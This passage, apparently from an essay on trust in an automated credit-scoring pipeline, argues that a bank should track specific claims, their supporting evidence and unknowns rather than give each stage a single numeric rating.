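if the faults are independent. They usually aren't, as the example of the auditor shows. Without knowing how they are related, one can say only that the chance lies between 65% and 95%.

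The lowest rating would be a better warning than the average, but it can also mislead. A 2 for retirement is little evidence of whether today's scores are right, though it matters a great deal to someone who may want to contest one in 2033. Which stages matter depends on the claim, which Jacovi and colleagues call the contract. For example, the claim that a score reflects the applicant's own payments depends mainly on how the seller and vendor handled the data, while the claim that the bank can reconstruct a refusal five years from now depends mainly on logging and archiving.

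A number also can't easily show that something is unknown. In Schlicker and colleagues' model, a person may conclude that a system meets a standard, that it doesn't, or that she doesn't know. If nobody has checked the seller's matching rule, rating it 5 out of 10 would make it look mediocre when it might be excellent or terrible. Schlicker and colleagues also expect people to combine cues in complicated ways, so that a single cue can change the whole assessment. This can be a bias, but it can also be reasonable. For example, proof that the seller merges people's records should outweigh six favourable reports from other stages.

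The bank could instead keep a short list of claims, each with the stages it depends on, the latest evidence and the date by which someone must check it again. It could mark a claim "unknown", as it would have marked "payment records belong to the right person" on the day of the refusal. An officer who saw that would have had a reason to ask the applicant whether all four missed payments were hers.
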